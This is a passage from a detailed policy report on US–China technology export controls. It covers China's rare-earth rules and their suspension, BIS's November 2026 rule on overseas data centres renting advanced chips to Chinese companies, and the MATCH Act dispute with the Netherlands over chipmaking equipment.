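- **Chinese goods.** The item was a listed rare-earth product from China.
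- **Chinese content.** The item was a listed foreign-made product, and listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value.
- **Chinese technology.** A foreign factory had made the listed item with Chinese technology for mining, smelting, separating or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets.

The first provision applied at once, and the other two were due to start on 1 December. The foreign-made products on the list were mainly magnets and the sputtering targets that chip factories use to deposit thin metal films.

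The content test resembles the American de minimis rule, and the technology test resembles the FDPR:

| | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home-country content allowed | Up to 25% of value for most destinations, 10% for a few, none for certain chipmaking machines | Less than 0.1% of value |
| Technology test | Made with listed US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from it | Made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
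| Products | From listed chips and machines to anything at all, depending on the rule | Listed rare-earth materials, magnets and targets |
| Shipments | Between foreign countries and within one | Between foreign countries |
| Restricted buyers | Entity List parties and, under the Affiliates Rule, companies they own by half or more | Foreign military users, parties on China's control and watch lists, and companies those parties own by half or more |
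| Advanced chips | Presumption of denial for many sales to China | Case-by-case review of materials for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory with 256 layers or more |
| Citizens' work abroad | US persons need a licence to support advanced Chinese chip factories | Chinese citizens need a licence to support foreign rare-earth production |

The content threshold attracted the most criticism. If a Japanese company sold $1 million of magnets to a German carmaker, $1,000 of listed Chinese metal in them would have brought the sale under Chinese law. The usual American limit would require more than $250,000 of controlled content, although BIS's limit of zero for some chipmaking machines is stricter than China's.

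China's technology test was narrower than the FDPR's. It depended on whether a factory used Chinese methods, whereas a single inspection system had been enough to bring Seagate's disk drives under the FDPR. The Chinese rules also covered a much smaller range of products than the versions of the FDPR for Huawei and other footnoted companies.

Enforcement would have worked in a similar way. Chinese officials cannot easily inspect a magnet factory in Japan, but they can refuse to license its next order of dysprosium. A magnet maker uses up dysprosium with every batch, whereas a chip factory can run an American machine for years, although it needs parts and servicing. A Chinese refusal could therefore disrupt production sooner than an American one, unless the magnet maker had a stockpile or another source.

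Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the rules a "global supply-chain power grab". China replied that they were lawful and not a ban, and that it would license civilian uses. It was awkward for Washington to object in principle, because China was claiming control over foreign products based on their Chinese inputs, much as the Reagan administration had done with American technology in the pipeline dispute.

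Beijing also complained that Washington had introduced new restrictions, including the Affiliates Rule, soon after the September trade talks in Madrid. The rule may have determined when China acted, but the rare-earth measures were too detailed to have been written in ten days, so officials had probably drafted them earlier.

### The truce

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on exports of critical software, both to start by 1 November. He and Xi then reached a truce at their meeting in South Korea on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its October controls.

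On 7 November, China suspended all six of its October announcements until 10 November 2026, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). It also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, the National Law Review reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

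China's tests for foreign-made goods had never taken effect, so Beijing gave up a threat in exchange for Washington giving up a rule that had been in force for six weeks. By trading away a measure it had justified on national security grounds, Washington also weakened that justification in any later legal dispute.

As the year ended, both governments extended their suspensions by two months. The American extension is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a final rule that BIS filed on 5 November and published on 9 November. China's commerce ministry announced its own extension on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

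| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls, including those on foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | In force |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the date for gallium and the other two metals. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of export restrictions on 16 American organisations.

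BIS has not repealed or revised the Affiliates Rule. The rule will return automatically in January unless BIS acts again, and BIS said in its November notice that it had not yet considered the public comments. An exporter signing a contract in December for delivery in February therefore has to check a buyer's owners without knowing whether the rule will apply.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without reaching a new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were expected to meet once more at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

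### China's rules against obeying foreign controls

While these suspensions were in force, China strengthened its law against foreign controls that apply outside the country that issued them. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on countering "improper" extraterritorial jurisdiction. Officials can declare a foreign measure improper and forbid people and companies to carry it out or help others do so. They can also put foreign organisations that promote or take part in such a measure on a "malicious entity list" and restrict their trade, investment and travel.

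China already had two similar instruments. Commerce ministry rules from January 2021 let officials forbid compliance with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, though a company can ask for an exemption. Those rules were better suited to countering American sanctions on Iran than American controls aimed at China. The anti-foreign sanctions law of June 2021, which the ministry had invoked against the Ascend guidance, also lets a party sue in a Chinese court if a company's compliance with foreign restrictions injures it. The 2026 regulations give officials a more general procedure, backed by a higher authority than the commerce ministry.

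Suppose that the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027 and Chinese officials declare it improper. A Japanese company has promised to supply American-made spare parts to an unlisted factory in Shanghai, half of which belongs to a company on the Entity List. None of its choices is safe:

- **Deliver the parts.** BIS can fine the company or cut off its American supplies. A Chinese order to deliver is no defence under the EAR.
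- **Refuse because of the American rule.** The factory can sue for its losses in China, and Chinese officials can penalise the company.
- **Apply to BIS for a licence.** Approval would solve the problem, but BIS refuses most applications for many listed companies. Chinese officials might also regard the application itself as a way of carrying out the American rule.
- **Ask China for an exemption.** This could protect the company if it refused to deliver, but officials have little reason to grant exemptions freely, since widespread compliance would defeat the purpose of their order.

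The factory can also ask BIS to exclude it from its owner's listing, or the listed owner can sell enough shares to bring its stake down to 49%. Selling shares is quicker, but the remaining stake would still be a warning sign the Japanese company has to investigate.

A company in this position may let the contract expire and cite a commercial reason, such as price or a parts shortage. Chinese officials would find that harder to punish than an open refusal, and BIS would have no reason to object. A company with a large Chinese business could also run it separately, with different suppliers and managers, so that fewer transactions fall under both sets of rules. Separation is expensive and gives Chinese factories a reason to replace their American parts.

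## Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could usually rent them in another country. BIS stated in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it took the same position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends instructions to a machine abroad and gets results back, but the machine does not move. Similarly, BIS did not treat a foreigner's remote use of a program as an export if the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

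These opinions predated the chip controls, and after October 2022 they left a large gap. A developer in Shenzhen needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to install a thousand Nvidia H100 processors in China. From late 2023 it also needed one to install them in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could use the same chips in a Malaysian company's data centre without a licence. The main exception was for cloud providers that knew a customer's model would support weapons or military intelligence, which BIS had warned about in May 2025. ByteDance reportedly became one of the largest users of rented Nvidia chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

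Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Their Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control a foreign person's use of an item over a network as well as the item's export. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed another version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

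BIS dealt with remote use through conditions on individual licences, such as those for the H200. These conditions did not cover chips already in countries where the buyer had needed no licence.

### Megaspeed

BIS issued a general rule on 16 November 2026, during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The company allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

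Under the rules then in force, a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia could generally rent the chips to Chinese customers legally, but sending the chips to China required a licence.

Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no processors. That suggests the chips were never installed at the site, but it does not show where they went. On 13 November, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips imported into the country had since left, and whether any such shipments were lawful.

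Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule came out, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the company reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek.

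The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been working on the rule before the resignation. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. But BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. It looks as though the White House did not want to leave the matter to the Commerce Department.

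### When a data centre needs a licence

The rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once and the public can comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. It refers to advanced AI chips as "SI" semiconductors, for "super intelligence", because an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use.

A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips, or computers containing them, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, whether in Norway, Japan or Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it too narrowly, as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

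With the H100's TPP of 15,832, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The limit is equivalent to roughly 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at about 36,000 each. Nvidia sells its newer processors in racks of 72, so five racks, or 360 chips, would exceed the limit.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI companies. If a training job used 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed, the cluster would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models. A capable Chinese developer can still do useful work below that threshold, because the same cluster could train a model like the one underlying DeepSeek's R1, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, in less than four months.

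An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Suppose a company has three sites around Johor and Singapore and uses 300 H100s at each to serve Chinese customers. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is

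3 × 300 × 15,832 ≈ 14.2 million,

and the company needs a licence. The firm advises operators to consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, because the change can count as an in-country transfer. If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, BIS requires a licence for the switch, whether or not the operator took part in the original export.

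BIS extended its controls to remote computing by regulating what the owner may do with the chip, which is already within US jurisdiction, without declaring that a computing service is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule considerably narrows the older opinions but does not completely overturn them.

Under the de minimis rule, someone reselling a foreign-made server might have argued that it contained too little controlled US content to count. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also ruled out this argument for covered US-origin items if the reseller knows of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

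BIS reviews applications from independent operators case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company faces for its own data centre abroad. BIS may prefer that Chinese companies rent because an independent operator can watch what they do and cut off their access.

### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS says an operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions". The Malaysian operator renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer can either apply for a licence or reduce the service to 757 chips.

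As with foundries, the threat of losing supplies may be more effective than a fine, because most cloud companies need to buy the next generation of chips to stay competitive.

Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have some reason to feel aggrieved. In 2025, a lawyer would probably have told a cloud company that it could rent H100s to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial use. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made several "significant but contestable" statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres with remote Chinese customers, and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns during the comment period.

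BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run huge shopping and video services outside China. It is also hard to police, because the same processors can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not be able to tell which they are doing.

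### Licences for five more countries

The rule also introduces a new licence requirement for advanced chips that are sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or that change hands within those countries, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

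The four South-East Asian countries are close to China and have fast-growing data-centre industries. Singapore and Malaysia had already featured in the server fraud case of February 2025. Brazil is further from the known smuggling routes, and its inclusion may have more to do with Chinese investment, since TikTok plans a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará.

Buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, do not need a licence, provided the seller reports the transactions monthly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Gayed gives 1 December as the first reporting deadline, less than two weeks after the rule took effect. BIS has published reporting instructions and answers to common questions on its website, and warns that the instructions may change.

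The exemption gives American cloud companies a clear advantage. Microsoft can bring 10,000 processors into Johor and leave the paperwork to its supplier, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. Customers have to consider whether the Malaysian company will get its chips at all. Gayed welcomes the rules because they favour American companies in some of the fastest-growing cloud markets. The governments concerned may see it differently, since several want domestic companies to own some of the computing power on their territory.

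One security argument for the distinction is that BIS can investigate and punish an American company much more easily than a foreign one. But ownership is only a rough guide to the risk of smuggling. The exemption covers American companies of every kind, and a small American reseller may pose a greater risk than Singapore's main telecoms company.

The data-centre threshold applies to American-owned companies too. If Microsoft rented 1,000 of its Johor H100s to a Chinese AI company, it would need a licence, just as a Malaysian operator would. The threshold also applies to the buyers in the UAE that BIS exempted from import licences in July.

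BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. The lower status could affect trade in many goods besides chips. Import restrictions would affect exporters with no connection to data centres, such as Malaysian glove makers or Thai car-parts factories. Washington would decide how much enforcement was enough.

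### Foundries and unapproved designers

BIS also tightened the foundry rule of January 2025. Until November, if a chip's designer was neither approved nor authorised, a foundry or packager could still clear the chip by attesting that the finished product had few enough transistors. BIS has now restricted this option for designers in places to which exports of advanced chips need a licence, and for some designers with parent companies there. BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

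Suppose a company in Penang designs a network switch chip with 20 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it. Under the earlier rule, TSMC could package the chip itself outside China, attest to the transistor count and ship it as an ordinary product. If that option is no longer open to a Malaysian designer, TSMC has to treat the chip as an AI processor unless BIS approves the company. Chinese designers of phone and car chips have the same problem.

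The new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia also closes part of the gap that Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about, because foundries can no longer ship an unvetted designer's chips there as freely. A front company in India or the Philippines might still try to order chips for Huawei, but the order would be illegal if the real customer was Huawei or any other Chinese company.

### The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule

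BIS used the same document to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after it had stopped enforcing the rule's country groups and quotas. Gayed lists what BIS removed:

- The worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips.
- The licence exceptions for companies in partner countries and for small orders.
- The approval programme for data-centre companies, with its national and universal status.
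- The control on the weights of advanced AI models, including the version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) that applied to models trained abroad.

A French company that trains an advanced model on Taiwanese-made processors can therefore give the weights to a Polish customer without breaking any American rule, enforced or not.

Gayed, who writes for investors, regards the repeal as one of the largest acts of deregulation in recent technology policy, which fairly describes its text but not its practical effect. A Malaysian cloud company could buy H100s without a licence on 18 November, because BIS was not enforcing the old requirement, but needed one the next day. Malaysia also lost the prospect of the quota it would have had under the old rule.

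The repeal settled some uncertainty about what was in force, such as the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that BIS introduced this requirement in 2023 as a control on end users, then moved it to the section on destinations in the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some sellers could reasonably wonder whether they still needed a licence for a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore. BIS did not confirm that they did until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026. It added that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had received without the necessary licence.

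BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule: the worldwide scope of the advanced computing FDPR and the licence exception for private manufacturers, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Morrison Foerster calls this a major development. The exception should allow server factories in Malaysia and Thailand to keep assembling machines for customers elsewhere, although a finished server that stays in Malaysia may need its own licence.

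The data-centre control depends on the worldwide scope. Without it, BIS would generally have no jurisdiction over a Taiwanese-made chip in a German data centre, and could not require a licence when the owner rented the chip to a Chinese developer. It is less clear whether BIS has jurisdiction over a chip that reached Germany before it made the scope worldwide in 2025.

### What a foreign-made chip now needs

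For the British-designed processor discussed earlier, which has a TPP of 12,000 and ships directly from a foundry in Taiwan, the data-centre threshold is exactly 1,000 chips.

| Buyer | Licence? |
|---|---|
| Chinese company, for use in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| The same company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Vietnamese or Saudi company, at home | Yes |
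| Singaporean cloud company, at home | Yes |
| American cloud company, in Singapore | No, if the seller files monthly reports and Chinese companies get no more than 1,000 of the chips |
| German cloud company, at home, with no Chinese customers | No |
| The same German company, renting 1,500 chips to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, reviewed case by case |
| The same German company, renting 1,500 chips to a Chinese shop for product recommendations | No |

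The German company can move from one row of the table to another even if its chips stay where they are. Before it signs a contract with a new customer, it has to find out who ultimately owns the customer and what the customer will do with the chips. BIS expects data centres, as well as chip exporters and foundries, to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control.

### Responses in South-East Asia

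The South-East Asian governments responded cautiously. In a joint statement on 17 November, Singapore's digital and trade ministries said the country was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws, including export controls (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). They also said they were talking to US authorities about the scope of the rule and how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies".

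That last phrase seems to contain Singapore's main request. An exemption for vetted Singaporean companies would remove much of the advantage that the rule gives their American competitors, and the UAE's list of approved buyers is a precedent. The ministries promised to act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws, which is narrower than a promise to enforce American ones.

Thailand came closest to endorsing the rule. Ang reports that Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice-minister for commerce, told CNBC the government was prepared for it and did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending American chips on to China. She said officials would examine companies more closely, "especially data centers". Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment.

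Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025, and its customs checks in the Megaspeed inquiry were under way days before BIS acted. It was still put on the list, which may discourage other governments from cooperating early in the hope of avoiding American controls. The 2022 rules on Russia, by contrast, rewarded cooperation by sparing countries that adopted matching restrictions.

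Data-centre companies were still working out what the rule meant for them. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre provider Digital Realty, said the day after the announcement that it was "still an interim rule". Companies like Digital Realty often rent space and power to tenants who bring their own computers. Renting from an American landlord would probably not exempt a Malaysian tenant's chips, because the exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips.

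### Will the rule work?

BIS calls the data-centre control "a logical extension" of the existing rules. If the purpose of refusing a Chinese company 1,000 processors is to stop it from training a model that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or espionage, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same processors in another country. After training, the company can copy the model's weights to China and run them on whatever chips it has there, so cutting off its access to the data centre at that point would not stop it from using the model.

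The counterargument is that rented chips are safer than smuggled or exported ones, because they stay in a building that officials can visit, and the operator can see how many chips a customer uses and switch them off. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent in Johor may turn to smugglers or to Huawei. These are good reasons to review applications case by case and make operators keep records, but weaker reasons to leave the business unregulated, since until November many operators did not have to tell anyone who their customers were.

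The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the administration's H200 licences for China. A European data centre now needs permission to rent ByteDance less than 1% of the computing power that Washington was reportedly willing to let it buy. Officials could answer that they approved those H200 sales individually, with conditions, and that the new rule only extends the same licensing system to rentals.

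Chinese companies could get round the rule in several ways. For example, a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and get 7,000 without any operator needing a licence. This would work poorly for training a large model, because chips at different sites could not exchange data quickly enough, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". It would work much better for running a finished model, because each group of chips can process users' queries independently. BIS wants to restrict that use as well as training.

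A Chinese founder could also move the company's headquarters to Singapore. The data-centre control depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based, so a genuine move would take the company outside it even if its engineers and investors stayed in China. Other companies may rent through an intermediary with no visible Chinese connection. The control covers such "indirect" access only if the operator knows of it, as the EAR broadly defines knowledge.

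Data centres inside the United States appear to be outside the new control. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip moved from Texas to Virginia. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without a licence, but not in Malaysia. BIS may have excluded domestic data centres because American officials can monitor them far more easily. The Remote Access Security Act would deal with the problem more directly by letting BIS control remote use.

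Enforcement will depend heavily on operators' own records. BIS can trace a shipment through customs documents, but a rental produces none, and a provider can move a customer from 700 chips to 1,400 in minutes. BIS will at least know from licence applications which data centres to ask about. For operators that do not apply, it will have to rely on informants, foreign governments and suppliers such as Nvidia, which may notice that a customer has ordered far more chips than its declared business needs.

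## The dispute over the MATCH Act, April to December 2026

BIS wrote most of the controls since 2020 itself and later suspended or withdrew several of them. In April 2026, members of Congress proposed a law that would give it much less discretion over controls on chipmaking equipment. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline for American allies to match US restrictions on selling such equipment to China and servicing it there. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies.

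### What the bill would restrict

Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, but two earlier versions show how the law would work. One is the original Senate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The other is the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered on 22 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Both contain two main controls:

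- **Chokepoint equipment for any buyer in China.** Sellers would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The control covers equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume to the standard of the world's leading supplier.
- **Almost anything for certain factories.** These are mainly Chinese plants that make advanced chips and plants belonging to Chinese toolmakers. They would lose access to every item that US law can cover, including spare parts, and foreign engineers would need a licence to service their machines.

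The Senate bill names immersion lithography machines and tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and making the vertical connections in stacked memory. The House text covers immersion machines through an entry on the Commerce Control List and drops one of that entry's technical limits so that more models are covered. ASML's sales of immersion machines to China are only partly restricted today (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

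Equipment would be hard to remove from the Senate's list. Chinese companies would have to make a comparable tool and produce enough to meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern, by which point China would have little need for imports. A Chinese tool would count as comparable only if chipmakers outside China were at least as willing to use it as the market leader's.

Suppose the Netherlands did not adopt matching controls. ASML's immersion machines would then face these rules under the House text:

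| Buyer | Now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned plant making older chips for cars | Dutch licence, decided case by case | US licence, presumption of denial |
| SMIC | Dutch licence, decided case by case | US prohibition |
| Samsung's existing plant in Xi'an | Dutch licence, decided case by case | No new restriction |
| A new plant that Samsung builds in China | Dutch licence, decided case by case | US licence, presumption of denial |

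Both versions exempt existing factories in China if a company based outside the countries of concern owns and runs them. That protects the Korean memory plants and TSMC's Nanjing factory from the new controls, but they would still need their annual permits from BIS.

### The deadline for allies

In December 2024 BIS exempted machines shipped from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, without requiring their governments to adopt the American controls. The MATCH Act would exempt only countries whose controls had "the same practical effect". The House text lists removing existing exemptions for allied suppliers as one way to bring their equipment under US law.

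The main provisions differed between versions, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported some of the terms that negotiators settled on in December:

| | Senate bill, April | House committee text, April | Reported terms, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | US permission, but no outright ban |
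| Expiry | None | After five years | Not reported |

Under the Senate bill, officials would extend US controls to an ally only after certifying that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could try to withhold that certification. The House text removed this option. Unless officials certified that every allied supplier country had acted, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls on those that had not.

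An ally could later get the US controls lifted by adopting its own. But under the House text, the US government would also monitor how the ally handled licence applications, and would have to reimpose the US controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its policy. The Dutch government could therefore keep issuing licences, but approving many applications could bring the US controls back.

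### From committee to the defence bill

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April with cosponsors from both parties. The Senate version followed on 13 April, sponsored by the Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. An unsigned explainer, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, gives the vote as 36 to 8.

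By July, lawmakers were trying to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

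The other two bills concern the chips themselves. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of processors as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months and also addresses remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had not signalled his support before. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to add the bills to the defence package.

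As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passing but had not become law. Congress still had to release the combined text and vote on it, and the president had to sign it. Late changes were possible, since in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from that year's defence bill.

If the president signed the bill on 20 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027. The Dutch controls of 2023 took effect about six months after the minister announced them, even though the government had already decided to act. An ally that opposed the policy could easily miss the deadline even if it did not deliberately delay.

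### The case for the bill

The bill's supporters want to end the mismatch between the American controls and the narrower Dutch and Japanese ones. Because of this mismatch, Lam Research may have to refuse an order that Tokyo Electron can accept. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that China has exploited the mismatch to keep improving its chip industry, according to LatestLY. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), an endorsement from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, calls the mismatch the "allied gap".

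The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, and the national security argument for fixing it is strong. But American companies would also lose business under the bill, because it tightens controls on US-made equipment. The unsigned explainer estimates that the three largest US toolmakers had about $19 billion of Chinese revenue at risk in 2025. These companies would benefit only if they valued equal treatment, or future sales elsewhere, more than the orders they lost.

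Supporters also want to restrict machines already in China. Chinese chipmakers bought many immersion machines before the controls tightened, and a ban on new sales doesn't affect those. But the machines need regular maintenance. The bill defines servicing to include calibration, repairs, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on adjusting the manufacturing process. Without the supplier's help, a factory could probably keep its machines running for a while by taking parts from some to repair others, but more of its chips would be defective and some machines would eventually stop.

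A countrywide ban on immersion machines would also spare officials from having to judge how buyers will use them. The machines can also make advanced chips, so an official who licenses one for car chips has to trust that the factory will not change its plans. But the ban would also stop sales to factories that make only car chips.

### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government objects both to the policy and to Washington's claim of authority to impose it. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, set out its position on 12 May in answers to a member of parliament (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). He said the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology.

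Sjoerdsma warned that such broad measures could cut chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable. He called the Dutch approach "surgical" and said an export control is not an export ban. Under EU law, he said, Dutch officials judge each application on its merits and do not single out countries. A presumption of denial for all of China would depart from both principles. The House text would let the Netherlands keep its own procedure if the results were the same, but that would leave officials very little room to judge each case on its merits.

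He said that every country is responsible for its own export control laws, an objection that would apply even to a restriction the Dutch government thought sensible. The Netherlands could regain the power to decide on licences by adopting the American restriction, as it did for ASML's older immersion machines in 2024, but this time American officials would check its decisions afterwards. Adopting the restriction would therefore only partly answer the objection to Washington's authority, and it would not address the objection to the policy.

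Sjoerdsma took these arguments to Washington in June, when he met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and members of Congress. He called it "exceptional" for him to bring his concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). In November the Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML as grounds for rejecting the bill.

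The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" on 27 November and said he would raise it with Trump at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). "Disproportionate" is an objection to the policy and could lead to a compromise on which machines or services to restrict, but a narrower list would not satisfy a government that rejects American jurisdiction altogether. In early December Jetten also called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state media article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

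### The EU, Japan and the toolmakers

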